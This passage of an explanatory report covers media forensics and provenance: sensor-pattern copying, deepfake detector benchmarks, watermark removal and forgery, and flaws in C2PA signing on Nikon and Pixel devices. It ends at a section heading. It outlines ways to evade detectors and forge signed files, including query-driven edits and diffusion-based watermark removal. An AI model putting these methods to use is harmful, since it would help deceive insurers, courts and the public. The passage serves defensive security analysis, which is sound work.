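An attacker who downloads enough of a photographer's pictures can also copy the pattern. They estimate *K* with the same formula, then multiply each pixel of a picture from another camera by 1 + *αK*, where *α* sets the strength. Goljan and colleagues confirm that this can fool the correlation test.

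They also found a defence. An estimate of the sensor's pattern averaged from 20 stolen pictures still contains a little of each picture's random noise, which the attacker pastes into the forgery along with the pattern. The photographer takes new pictures to get a separate estimate of *K*, and uses it to predict how strongly each old picture should correlate with the forgery if the two shared only the sensor's pattern. A picture that correlates more strongly than predicted is probably one the attacker used.

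The defence works less well if the attacker averages 100 pictures instead of 20, because each picture then leaves a fainter trace. The defence also needs either some of the stolen pictures or at least two forgeries made with the same copied pattern. A photographer accused in court may have these, but a system that receives one picture from a stranger won't.

### Traces of compression and editing

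Other methods detect traces of the software that processed a picture. JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. If someone edits the picture and saves it with a different step, the software rounds the numbers again. For example, rounding to multiples of 5 and then to multiples of 3 turns 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 into 0, 6, 9, 15 and 21. This leaves out 3, 12 and 18, which a picture compressed only once would normally contain. If these gaps appear in most of the picture but not around one object, someone may have pasted that object in.

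Most camera sensors measure only one of the three primary colours at each pixel, and the camera calculates the other two from neighbouring pixels. This creates regular relationships between neighbouring pixels, which enlarging or rotating an object in the image disturbs. Examiners also look for duplicated regions, shadows that imply different light sources, and colour fringes that don't fit a single lens.

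Many of these traces show that software changed the file, but not that anyone meant to deceive. A messaging service that compresses every photograph produces the same double rounding as a forger, and may also erase the finer traces of an earlier edit. Inconsistencies are more informative. If the claimed camera never uses the file's compression settings, the file at least didn't come straight from that camera.

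### Detectors trained on generated media

A fully generated picture has no camera history to check, so most current tools are classifiers trained on many genuine and generated files. The detector in *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first applies fixed filters that suppress the subject and bring out fine texture. One subtracts a smoothed copy of the picture, much as the sensor-noise method does. Another shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and keeps the detail lost in the process. A second branch measures how the picture's detail is spread across coarse and fine wave patterns, and a small network combines the results into a score.

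Such detectors often do extremely well on files like those they were trained on, and much worse on others. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, on social media or through the free checking service TrueMedia.org. They tested commercial products and open-source detectors, the latter both as published and after retraining on 60% of the collection.

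| | Average fall in AUROC, open-source detectors | Best accuracy after retraining | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 50% | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 48% | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 45% | 69% | 82% |

(The falls are relative to each detector's result on its original test data.)

An AUROC that falls by half from near 100% is close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Retraining helped most with audio, but the audio figures are probably too favourable. When Chandra and colleagues couldn't trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible flaws and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. The labels therefore partly reflect what such detectors can already identify.

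Commercial detectors' lead on images may come more from careful training than from secret methods. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised the accuracy of one of the open-source image detectors from 63% to 81% by tuning its training settings better.

One reason detectors transfer poorly is that they learn shortcuts. If the genuine pictures in a training set are compressed and the generated ones are not, a detector can score well by recognising compression. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that compression and resolution distorted results on GenImage, a widely used collection of millions of pictures. For face swaps, *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) points to evidence that many detectors learn to recognise the people in the training videos instead of the manipulation, and recommends testing detectors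 on people who don't appear in those videos.

Another cause is that generators change. Ding and colleagues assembled 253,200 pictures, half of them from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026, and saved them all as JPEGs so that detectors couldn't tell them apart by file format. The best of 15 published detectors was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three of the detectors flagged at most 0.2% of the generated pictures. Changing their thresholds wouldn't have made them reliable, because their scores barely separated generated pictures from real ones.

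After retraining on 12,660 of these pictures, several detectors exceeded 80% accuracy, and the new detector did best at 88.5%. Ding and colleagues then tested the new detector on two other recent collections without further training.

| Test pictures | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIGI-26, same generators as in training | 87% | 10% |
| DailyBench | 65% | 26% |
| Treasure-37 | 84% | 47% |

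An operator who retrained this detector in autumn 2026 and measured a 10% false positive rate could therefore find that it flags nearly half of the genuine pictures from another source. Thresholds were also a problem in *VendorBench-100*, in which Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 tools. Some were good at ranking fakes above genuine pictures but had a badly placed default threshold, so a high AUROC overstated how well they worked as supplied.

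In Microsoft's more optimistic estimate, Young and colleagues speculate that proprietary detectors could be about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody has altered the file to fool the detector. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult pictures from leading generators, so more than three in ten of the flagged pictures were genuine. The two figures are compatible because one measures accuracy and the other precision, under different conditions. An insurer can't choose which generator a fraudster uses, so the 95% is close to a best case.

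### Edited files and files that have been around

Fakes that have already circulated are even harder to detect. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 generated or edited pictures from news reports, fact-checking sites and social posts, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised image detectors averaged 58% accuracy, weighting fakes and photographs equally. One of them had averaged 95% on eight other benchmarks but scored 61% on this one, because it detected only 23% of the fakes. General-purpose models averaged 73%, partly because they could draw on some knowledge of the events shown.

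The collection also includes 20 edited pictures paired with their originals. In 17 of the pairs, most of the 24 systems tested accepted both versions. One edited photograph, with two parked vehicles removed, had been submitted as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. No system accepted the original and rejected the edit. Insurers face a similar problem when a customer submits a photograph of their real car with a fake dent added.

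Chandra and colleagues found the same weakness in video. Accuracy was 31% lower on videos in which only some of the faces were fake. Retraining roughly halved that gap but widened the gap for videos with edits outside the face, such as altered objects, from 17% to 35%. Most video detectors are built on the assumption that a fake video is fake throughout and that the evidence is in the face.

In audio, background music lowered the accuracy of retrained detectors by 18%, mostly because they missed more fakes. Makers of fake recordings often add music anyway. Accuracy was also 7% lower for languages other than English. Young and colleagues consider fake speech hard to detect because voices, accents, microphones and compression vary so much, and suggest combining voice checks with other identity checks.

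Ordinary handling of a file can defeat a detector. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites a benchmark by Sumsub in which simple changes in quality defeated most open-source detectors. Recompression and resizing remove fine texture, which contains much of the evidence. A messaging service's compression can therefore help a forger who knows nothing about detectors.

A more capable forger adapts to the detector. In Microsoft's experiments, attacks made without access to a detector's internals succeeded 41% of the time. After the researchers trained the detector on images from these attacks, the rate fell to 2%. They expect this kind of training to stop less sophisticated attackers. But the 2% rate is weak evidence of how the retrained detector would handle a new attack designed against it. Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors with attacks of that kind.

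Access to the detector makes such attacks much easier. An attacker can submit a forgery, change it slightly, submit it again and keep any change that lowers the confidence score. If the detector returns only "real" or "fake", most small changes don't alter the result, so the attacker has little to guide the search. Young and colleagues therefore advise companies to give access only to trusted partners, limit the number of queries and hide the confidence score.

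### Watermarks as deliberate traces

A developer can avoid the search for accidental traces by having the generator leave one on purpose. A simple watermark works like the sensor's pattern. The developer picks a secret pattern *w* that assigns +1 or −1 at random to each pixel, and adds it to the picture at a low strength *α*:

*J′* = *J* + *αw*

To detect the mark, the developer multiplies each pixel by its value in *w* and averages the results. The positive and negative terms nearly cancel in an unmarked picture, and the mark raises the average by *α*. Suppose a picture has a million pixels whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50, and *α* is 1. Nobody would see a change of one brightness level. Chance alone moves the average by about 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05, so the mark raises it by 20 standard deviations. Enough of the mark can remain after compression to be detected.

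Newer systems generally train one neural network to embed the mark and another to read it. The mark can also carry an identification number. The best-known example is Google's SynthID, which the generator embeds as it creates the picture, according to Deshmukh and colleagues. If someone has stripped the signed record of a file's origin, the mark can also be used to find that record.

Most such watermarks are robust, meaning they should survive editing. Young and colleagues also describe fragile ones, which even mild changes invalidate. A fragile mark is better suited to detecting tampering, but ordinary compression can break it just as an attacker's edit would.

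Visible marks are easy to remove: NewsGuard removed Sora's logo with a free tool. Removing invisible marks takes more skill. One method adds noise to the picture and has an image generator clean it up, which redraws the fine detail and can erase the mark. Young and colleagues cite research that removed invisible watermarks almost completely from images and audio with little loss of quality. They also cite a finding that editing with a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, can break marks designed to survive ordinary distortions. An ordinary AI edit might therefore remove a mark by accident.

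An attacker can also forge a watermark so that a genuine picture tests as AI-generated. A politician caught on camera, for example, could use a forged mark to dismiss the footage. If a generator uses the same pattern every time, the attacker can estimate it from many marked pictures and add it to a genuine one. Goljan and colleagues compare stealing a camera's pattern to this older attack on watermarks. If the mark is visible, the attacker only needs to copy a logo. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* warns that people may take such a logo at face value and never check a more reliable record.

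Even a real watermark can mislead. It shows that a generator or editor that adds watermarks produced the file, but it doesn't by itself show how much of the scene is invented. Someone can also run a genuine photograph through a generator to get a similar picture, then use a detector's correct finding that the copy is synthetic to cast doubt on the original. Young and colleagues describe this as an attack on detectors, and it would work equally well with a watermark.

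A public watermark reader gives attackers the same help as a public detector. They can change a picture until the reader stops finding the mark, or change a genuine photograph until the reader finds one. Keeping the reader secret would prevent this, but then most people and AI systems couldn't check for the mark. Young and colleagues want companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or different keys, before they release a reader. If the public reader recognises only one of two marks, an attacker who fools it may leave the other mark intact for investigators.

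Legislators have put more weight on public access to detection tools. The California AI Transparency Act, as Young and colleagues summarised it in January 2026, requires companies to offer a public tool that detects content from their generators. It also requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues doubt that any current method is permanent, and the public tool makes removal easier.

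A missing watermark does not show that a picture is a photograph. Watermarking depends on voluntary adoption, as Deshmukh and colleagues point out, and a detector for one company's watermark usually can't recognise another's. Suppose half of the pictures an insurer receives are AI-generated and 60% of those carry a readable watermark. For every 100 photographs, there are 40 generated pictures without a readable watermark, so about 29% of the pictures without one are generated. Fraudsters who know about the check will choose a generator that doesn't add a watermark.

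### Why a better detector can mislead more

Young and colleagues describe a paradox in which each forgery a detector misses does more harm as the detector improves, because people trust it more. The total harm can still fall, depending on how fast trust grows. Suppose a detector catches 70% of forgeries, and 20% of readers treat a clean result as proof. The average forgery then convinces 0.3 × 20% = 6% of readers by passing the detector. If a better detector catches 90% but 80% of readers trust it, the figure rises to 0.1 × 80% = 8%. If the detector catches 95% and trust stays the same, the figure falls to 4%. Young and colleagues give no measurements of how trust responds to accuracy, so the paradox is a reason for caution, not for preferring a worse detector.

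The paradox is more serious when attackers adapt, because users' trust in a detector is based on how well it catches ordinary forgeries. If half of all files are forged, and a detector catches 95% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine files, then 5% of the files that pass are forged. Some attacks that Young and colleagues cite have cut the detection rate to 30%, which would raise that share to 42%. Users would still see the same clean result, so they would have no reason to trust it less.

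Young and colleagues think detectors are most useful to forensic experts, who know how the tools fail. When an AI system calls a detector automatically, no such expert reviews the result. The operator can still require a further check whenever the detector flags an input, and prevent the system from authorising a payment based on a clean result alone.

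## Signed media files and the C2PA standard

A forensic detector has to infer a file's history from traces in its content. Cameras, editing software and generators can instead record that history as they make the file and then sign the record. The best-known format for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The signed record attached to a file is called a C2PA manifest, and companies usually present it to the public as "Content Credentials".

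C2PA (2025) preferred existing standards, such as the X.509 certificates that websites also use, to new ones. The failures of 2025 and 2026 came from devices that signed things they shouldn't have, and from checks that validators skipped or the specification left open. They had little to do with the underlying cryptography.

### How a camera makes a manifest

In version 2.3 of the specification, dated January 2026, C2PA (2026) gives the example of a photograph. The camera works roughly as follows:

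1. It collects assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time and the place.
2. It hashes the file and stores the hash as another assertion.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim, together with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with its private key.
5. It can obtain a timestamp for the signature from a time-stamping authority, a service that signs a note of the current time.
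6. It puts the assertions, claim, signature and certificate into the manifest and embeds the manifest in the file.

The hash in the second step can't cover the entire file, because the manifest is part of the file and contains the hash. The camera therefore defines an exclusion range, a set of bytes that the hash skips.

If someone crops the picture, the stored hash no longer matches it. An editing program that supports the standard adds a second manifest with a new hash, a description of the change and a reference to the first manifest. A verifier can check only the newest manifest's hash against the finished picture. Anyone who wants to know what the crop removed has to trust the editing program's description, unless they have the original.

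### What a validator checks

A validator is a program that reads the manifest and tests it. Its main checks are these:

- **Signature:** Does it match the claim and the public key in the certificate?
- **Certificate:** Did an authority on C2PA's trust list issue it, and has the issuer revoked it since, for example because someone stole the key?
- **Timestamp:** Did the signature exist while the certificate was valid? Certificates expire, and the timestamp is meant to keep older signatures verifiable.
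- **Assertions:** Does each one match its hash in the claim?
- **Content:** Does the file match the stored hash?

The content check is extremely sensitive. The smallest possible picture is a single grey pixel, whose brightness fits in one byte. If the brightness is 97, the SHA-256 hash of that byte begins with ca978112. If it is 98, a difference nobody could see, the hash begins with 3e23e816. The same happens in a photograph with millions of pixels, so a forger who changes one of them has to change the manifest too. Each repair only moves the problem to another check:

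| What the forger changes | Which check fails |
|---|---|
| One pixel | Content: the file doesn't match the stored hash |
| The pixel and the stored hash | Assertions: the hash assertion doesn't match the claim |
| The pixel, the stored hash and the claim | Signature: it doesn't match the new claim |
| All of these, with a new signature from the forger's own key | Certificate: no authority on the trust list issued it |

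A forger who signs with a new key can produce an internally consistent manifest. Only the trust list distinguishes it from a genuine one, so a validator that ignores the list cannot detect the forgery.

An AI system has to validate a picture file as it arrived, because software usually resizes the picture before the model receives it, and the resized copy won't match the hash. The system then has to pass the validation result to the model separately.

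### A false statement that validates

The C2PA specification covers only whether the assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. None of these checks tests whether an assertion is true, and C2PA's guiding principles exclude judging whether provenance data are "good" or "bad".

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that it takes little to give a picture a false history. They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, and embedded an invisible watermark in each. They then signed the pictures with either an honest or a misleading manifest. The honest manifest recorded that an AI model had created the picture. The misleading one recorded that a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" had edited it. It also left out the field for the kind of source,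 as the specification allows.

Suppose a customer sends an insurer a generated picture of a dented car with the misleading manifest. The file matches its hash because nobody has changed it since it was signed. The assertions match the claim, and the signature matches both. The timestamp correctly shows when someone signed the file. So the manifest is intact, even though its account of the picture is false.

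Nemecek and colleagues signed the pictures in this experiment with a certificate they had issued themselves, so a validator that checks the trust list would report an unknown signer. To avoid that warning, a forger would have to get a listed program or device to sign the false statement.

One proposed method compares the manifest with the watermark and flags a picture if the watermark indicates an AI generator that the manifest doesn't mention. It classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including some that had been compressed or cropped before signing. But the researchers had put a watermark they could read into every generated picture whose manifest they wanted to contradict. Without a readable watermark, the method has nothing to compare with the manifest and wouldn't flag the picture.

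### The camera that signed other cameras' pictures

On 27 August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found the first serious failure of a trusted device, a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* explains that the mode merges a new shot with an earlier raw file from the memory card, and that the camera signed the result without checking where the earlier file came from.

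In his first demonstration, Horshack used a file from a second Z6III that had no signing certificate. He left the lens cap on the signing camera, so it added only a black frame to the merged picture. A public verification tool accepted the result as a genuine photograph from the signing camera.

Horshack then converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner into Nikon's raw format, and the camera signed that too. The signed file contained a digital copy of the picture, not a photograph of a screen. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* quotes his account of the experiment.

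The camera had made a false assertion about the origin of its pixels and then signed it correctly, so Horshack didn't have to steal the key or break the signature algorithm. The flaw has two simple fixes. The camera can reject unsigned files in this mode, or it can leave multiple exposures unsigned.

Nikon suspended its certificate service and told users it would revoke every certificate issued since the launch. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone*, the suspension only stopped cameras from getting new certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. Revocation was therefore the only measure that could work against a deliberate forger, and it depended on other companies' validators.

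Most of those didn't check for revocation. The code to do so existed, but the available tools left it switched off by default. When Horshack turned it on, his forgeries were correctly rejected, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check standard.

Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, according to Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues. More than six months later, they tested the pug picture in two validators. Adobe's reported a valid signature and the other an invalid one, but neither reported that the certificate had been revoked.

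Even when revocation works, it invalidates the credentials of honest photographs signed with the same certificates as the forgeries. Nikon therefore had to tell its early customers that their pictures' credentials no longer counted as proof of provenance.

### Faults in the specification

The Nikon tests were part of a broader study, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), which includes the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In a formal analysis, researchers write a protocol's messages as precise rules and use software to work out how an exchange could unfold if an attacker can intercept and replace messages. The study covered version 2.2 of the specification, several validators, and the programme that certifies products.

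C2PA claims two security properties: a validator should detect tampering with the manifest's claim and changes to the bytes that the hash covers. Golaszewski and colleagues add three that they consider essential: the signer and the validator should agree on the timestamp, different validators should reach the same verdict, and a validator should detect a change to any part of the file. They conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five.

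Despite that verdict, a changed pixel still breaks the hash if nobody has misused the signing key. All five properties fail largely because the revocation check is optional. An attacker with a stolen key can sign anything, and a validator that doesn't check for revocation will keep accepting it. The other faults are narrower, but an attacker can exploit them without a stolen key.

To protect privacy, C2PA made it optional for validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked. The permitted method is to ask the issuer about that particular certificate, which reveals to the issuer that someone is looking at a file signed with it. The specification forbids downloading a list of all revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the forbidden method is more private than the permitted one, because downloading the whole list doesn't reveal which certificate is being checked.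 They would make the check compulsory and find a private way to do it.

The camera's signature protects the picture and the timestamp protects the signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. The researchers did this, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. If the time-stamping authority is honest, the new date can only be later than the true one. An attacker could still make a photograph of last month's hail damage look like evidence of yesterday's storm, provided the certificate is still valid. The proposed fix is to include timestamped evidence in the signed assertions, so that replacing it breaks the signature.

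**Unprotected bytes.** A device may put more than the manifest into the exclusion range. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the GPS location there so that a photographer could remove it later without invalidating the signature. But this also lets anyone change the location without invalidating the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues gave a Pixel photograph a false location, and a certified validator displayed it without detecting the change. They suggest handling such deletions with additional signatures. For instance, if the location had its own signature, someone could remove it but not replace it with another.

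The researchers found pictures that one validator called valid and another invalid, and validators that disagreed about whether a picture was AI-generated. One cause is missing information. Even in version 2.3 of the specification, a program that makes a manifest doesn't have to state which version it followed, and rules differ between versions. Certification hasn't solved this. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says the certification programme ensures that products behave consistently and predictably. But Golaszewski and colleagues, who want independent security audits, write that the programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products, sets no security requirements for validators, and doesn't examine how a product works or its source code. The contradictory results are good evidence for their side.

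Signatures on media files can expire. A picture from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires officials to keep some election records for longer than that, 22 months. Under the C2PA specification, a signature with a trusted timestamp is meant to be checkable indefinitely, but the failure shows that this depends on signers and validators handling timestamps correctly.

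Some of the researchers' suggestions went into the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard. The latest version, 2.4, released in April 2026, addresses none of their remaining concerns. The researchers call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. An operator whose system runs its own validator can fix the worst fault now by switching on the revocation check, and can treat locations and dates as unconfirmed.

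### Assurance levels and the Pixel 10

Better validators would still have accepted the pug until Nikon revoked the certificate, because validators accept whatever a trusted signer asserts. The signer's own security therefore matters a great deal, and C2PA's certification programme rates it with assurance levels. Young and colleagues note that, as of version 2.3, a signing certificate can also record how secure the signing device or program is, so a validator could treat a well-protected phone differently from an ordinary desktop program.

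The Pixel 10's camera app has Assurance Level 2, the highest level defined when the phone came out in 2025. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains how Google achieved it. The system relies on attestation, a device's cryptographic report of the hardware and software it is running.

When the camera app needs a signing key, a separate security chip called Titan M2 generates one and keeps the private half inside. The phone then sends Google's certificate authority an attestation showing that the phone is a genuine device, that it started up with a certified version of Android, how recent its security patches are, which app requested the key, and that the chip created the key. The authority issues a certificate only if all of this is in order.

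Each key signs only one picture, because reusing a key would let anyone link a photograph posted anonymously to one posted under the photographer's name. The phone also keeps a protected clock that its user can't set, so it can sign timestamps without an internet connection. The clock synchronises when the phone is online and keeps running as long as the phone stays on.

The camera signs every JPEG photograph it takes, not just those made with AI. Lynch and Hanna explain this with the "implied truth effect", in which people wrongly assume that unlabelled pictures are real if only synthetic ones carry a label.

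This design blocks more attacks than the Z6III's. A forger can't copy the key out of the chip, install a modified camera app, or replace Android with an altered version without the attestation revealing it. But Lynch and Hanna state that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need the latest security patches.

### A genuine key and a false picture

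When that condition fails, a forged file can pass as a camera original. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (August 2026), the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image that a C2PA verification site reported as an unedited photograph from the Pixel camera app. He also uploaded a forged video to YouTube, which labelled it as captured with a camera.

A forger can get a certificate for a compromised phone because attestation reports only how the phone started and which updates it has. If an attacker uses a security flaw to take control of the operating system while the phone is running, neither changes. The phone did start with genuine, certified software, so the report is accurate and Google's authority issues the certificate.

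The security chip protects the key from being copied, and Buchanan never extracted it. But the chip doesn't stop an attacker from using the key to sign a false picture. It receives data from the operating system, not directly from the sensor, and signs them for the app that owns the key. An attacker who controls the operating system can make a request that appears to come from the camera app and supply any picture. The resulting signature passes every test a validator can run.

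The usual fix for a flaw like this is to patch the software and refuse to certify phones that haven't installed the patch. Buchanan gives two reasons why this isn't enough. First, attackers sometimes have a working method before a patch exists, as they did for fully updated Pixel phones when he wrote. Governments and forensics companies also collect such methods in secret, and they are among the signers one would least want forging evidence. Second, cheap physical attacks on a phone's hardware can have the same effect, and an update usually can't change the hardware.

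From this he concludes that C2PA on Android is broken in a way that nobody can realistically patch. That is somewhat too strong as a general claim about hardware attacks, because by his own account an update to a Samsung phone stopped the attack he had used on it. It holds up better as a claim about how much a signature proves. A valid Pixel signature now rules out only forgers who lack the skill or the tools, and the number who have both changes as new flaws are found and patched.

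Buchanan says he reported the problems to the companies concerned at least 90 days before publishing. The only reaction he records is that the "captured with a camera" label disappeared from his video on the day of publication. He assumes that Google removed the label by hand, and he replaced the link with a link to another forged video.

Removing one label doesn't affect the other pictures that a compromised phone may have signed, and the Pixel's privacy design probably makes those harder to deal with. Nikon could revoke every certificate from a known period, but Google deliberately made it impossible to link one phone's certificates to each other. Even after identifying a compromised phone, Google would have no list of that phone's certificates to revoke.

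A more lasting fix would move the signature closer to the sensor, so that the operating system can't supply the picture. Young and colleagues had already concluded that trustworthy provenance from cameras and recorders needs secure enclaves, areas of the hardware that the rest of the device can't interfere with. Lynch and Hanna say that Google is working with C2PA on higher assurance levels that reach deeper into the hardware. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that Apple has since published a design, Reference Image, that signs pixel data at the sensor.

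### Missing manifests

Most files that reach an AI system have no manifest, either because nobody made one or because it was lost along the way. When a website recompresses an upload, the file no longer matches the hash in its manifest. The website can then keep the invalid manifest, add its own, or remove it.

The standard has a partial remedy called soft binding. The signer stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and links it to the picture through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint (a soft hash of the picture). A validator that receives a picture without a manifest can use either one to look up the stored copy.

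The lookup can return a record that belongs to another picture. Nemecek and colleagues point out that attackers can construct a picture whose fingerprint matches that of a different one. Suppose a customer paints a small scratch onto a photograph of an undamaged car and sends it to an insurer. The fingerprint may still match, in which case the insurer would recover a manifest that accurately describes the original photograph but omits the scratch. If the repository has a stored original, comparing it with the received file would reveal the scratch.

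Adoption is growing from a low base. Photoshop supports the standard, as do some cameras from Nikon, Leica and Sony. Version 2.3 extended it to plain text documents and to live video, which matters for systems that watch a continuous feed. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) reports that the app began to display manifests in September 2026, but only on Android and only for someone who opens the file's details. In October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a trial of the standard on the British government's own content.

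C2PA-style labels are less common among AI image generators, which make forgery easy. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 18% of these generators used such labels and 38% had adequate watermarking. While manifests are this rare, an insurer that required a signed photograph with every claim would reject most honest claims.

### How long a signature lasts

Even a valid signature from an uncompromised camera can be trusted only while the cryptography behind it remains secure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the findings are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithms and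 didn't mention signed media.

The statement therefore is not evidence that anyone can forge a C2PA signature or that existing ones are worthless, but it does give C2PA a reason to plan for that possibility. The only signature algorithms in version 2.3's list of references are RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA. The last two use elliptic curves, and none of the three is post-quantum. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). His remark is advice about what to replace, and doesn't disclose what the researchers found.

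The consequences of breaking a signature scheme depend on the kind of break. In the worst case, an attacker could calculate a private key from the matching public key. Every manifest contains a certificate with a public key, so an attacker could use any signed picture online to sign others as if they came from the same camera. The Pixel uses a new key for each picture, but this would help little, because the attacker could target the certificate authority's private key instead and use it to issue new certificates.

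A break in the signature scheme would cause more trouble for an archive than for a system that checks files on arrival. If an insurer's system validated a photograph in 2025 before paying a claim, a later break wouldn't undo that check, because as far as anyone knows, nobody could forge the signature in 2025. A court that first examined the same photograph in 2035, after the break, would have a harder problem, because a forger could have made the file the week before and dated it 2025.

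A timestamp normally shows when a file was signed, but it is itself a signature, so a forger can fake it too if the time-stamping authority also used a broken algorithm. Someone can guard against this by obtaining a new timestamp before the break, with a post-quantum signature that covers the whole file and its old manifest. Suppose an archive does this in 2027 and an attack on the old algorithm becomes practical in 2030. A court can then establish that the file, including its signature, already existed in 2027. If the archive waits until 2031, the new timestamp shows only that the file existed in 2031, when forgers could already have made it.

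A stored hash can do the same job more simply. If only the signature algorithms are weak, hash functions still work, so an archive that recorded a photograph's hash in 2025 can confirm in 2035 that the file has not changed. The court then has to trust the archive's records instead of the signature.

New cameras would have to change as well. A common type of ECDSA signature takes up 64 bytes. One made with the smallest version of ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, takes up 2,420 bytes, which is still negligible next to a photograph of several megabytes. Devices already sold are harder to change, since a security chip designed for elliptic curves may not be able to produce the new signatures even after an update.

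Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, and that American companies aren't the only ones doing such research. Signatures made before their announcement therefore can't be assumed reliable, because someone else could have found the same weaknesses earlier and kept quiet. Adding a new timestamp can't rule out a forgery made before it.

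## Signing at the sensor, and what happens in front of it

Buchanan's forgeries worked because each picture passes through the phone's operating system before the security chip signs it. If the image sensor signs its own readings, an attacker can't alter or replace the picture afterward without breaking the signature.

| Where signing takes place | What an attacker can control to get a false picture signed |
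|---|---|
| An editing program | The file, the program, the computer, or anything before them |
| A phone's security chip, at the operating system's request | The operating system, the link from the sensor, or the sensor |
| The image sensor | The sensor, or the light that reaches it |

Software still has to turn the sensor's raw readings into a viewable picture by calculating the missing colours at each pixel, correcting for the lens and adjusting the brightness. Each step changes the data, which invalidates the sensor's signature. A system that signs at the sensor therefore needs a trustworthy place to do the processing and a signer for the result.

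### Apple Reference Image

Apple's solution, released in September 2026 with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, is to process the picture on its own servers. In its technical paper, Apple (2026) borrows terms from film photography: the phone stores a signed "digital negative", which the servers develop. The process works as follows:

1. The photographer turns on Reference mode, and the sensor restarts in a state in which its own firmware can't modify the pixel data.
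2. The sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture, together with its own metadata and a recent timestamp.
3. The phone's security chip, the Secure Enclave, signs the few values that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the limits of any digital zoom.
4. The phone obtains a second timestamp and stores everything as the negative.
5. If the photographer decides to develop the negative, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers that Apple designed so that even Apple can't see the data on them.
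6. The servers check the signatures and turn the readings into a JPEG, which Apple's signing service signs.

Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor generates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the private key. Gregory has worked on trustworthy camera apps at the human rights organisation WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch. The servers also check that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone, according to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026).

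This design should stop two attacks that worked on other devices. Jang's adapter, which replaces the camera with a laptop, has no sensor key, so it can't produce a valid negative. Buchanan's method should fail too, because controlling the operating system doesn't let an attacker sign a picture of their choice with the sensor's key.

The two timestamps address a weakness that Golaszewski and colleagues found in C2PA, where an attacker could replace a photograph's timestamp with a later one. An iPhone requests a signed token containing the current time from Apple every 15 minutes on average, and keeps the latest one. Nobody can have a token before Apple issues it, so a photograph can't be older than the token that the sensor signed with it. The second timestamp shows that the photograph already existed when Apple issued that timestamp. If the token is from 14:00 and the second timestamp is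 from 14:11, the sensor recorded the picture between those two times.

An attacker who controls the phone could hold back newer tokens or delay the second timestamp, but this would only widen the interval, which would still contain the true time. If a customer photographed hail damage in May and waited until after a storm in June to get the second timestamp, the insurer would see an interval of a month and have good reason to ask questions. An honest hiker without reception can also end up with a wide interval, because a phone that was offline adds the second timestamp later, according to TechSpot.

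The final signature combines two algorithms, RSA-3072 and the post-quantum ML-DSA-87. If a verifier requires both parts to be valid, a forger has to break both algorithms. This protects finished pictures, but if someone could forge a sensor's own signature, Apple's servers might develop a forged negative and sign the resulting picture.

### Trusting Apple, and revoking its mistakes

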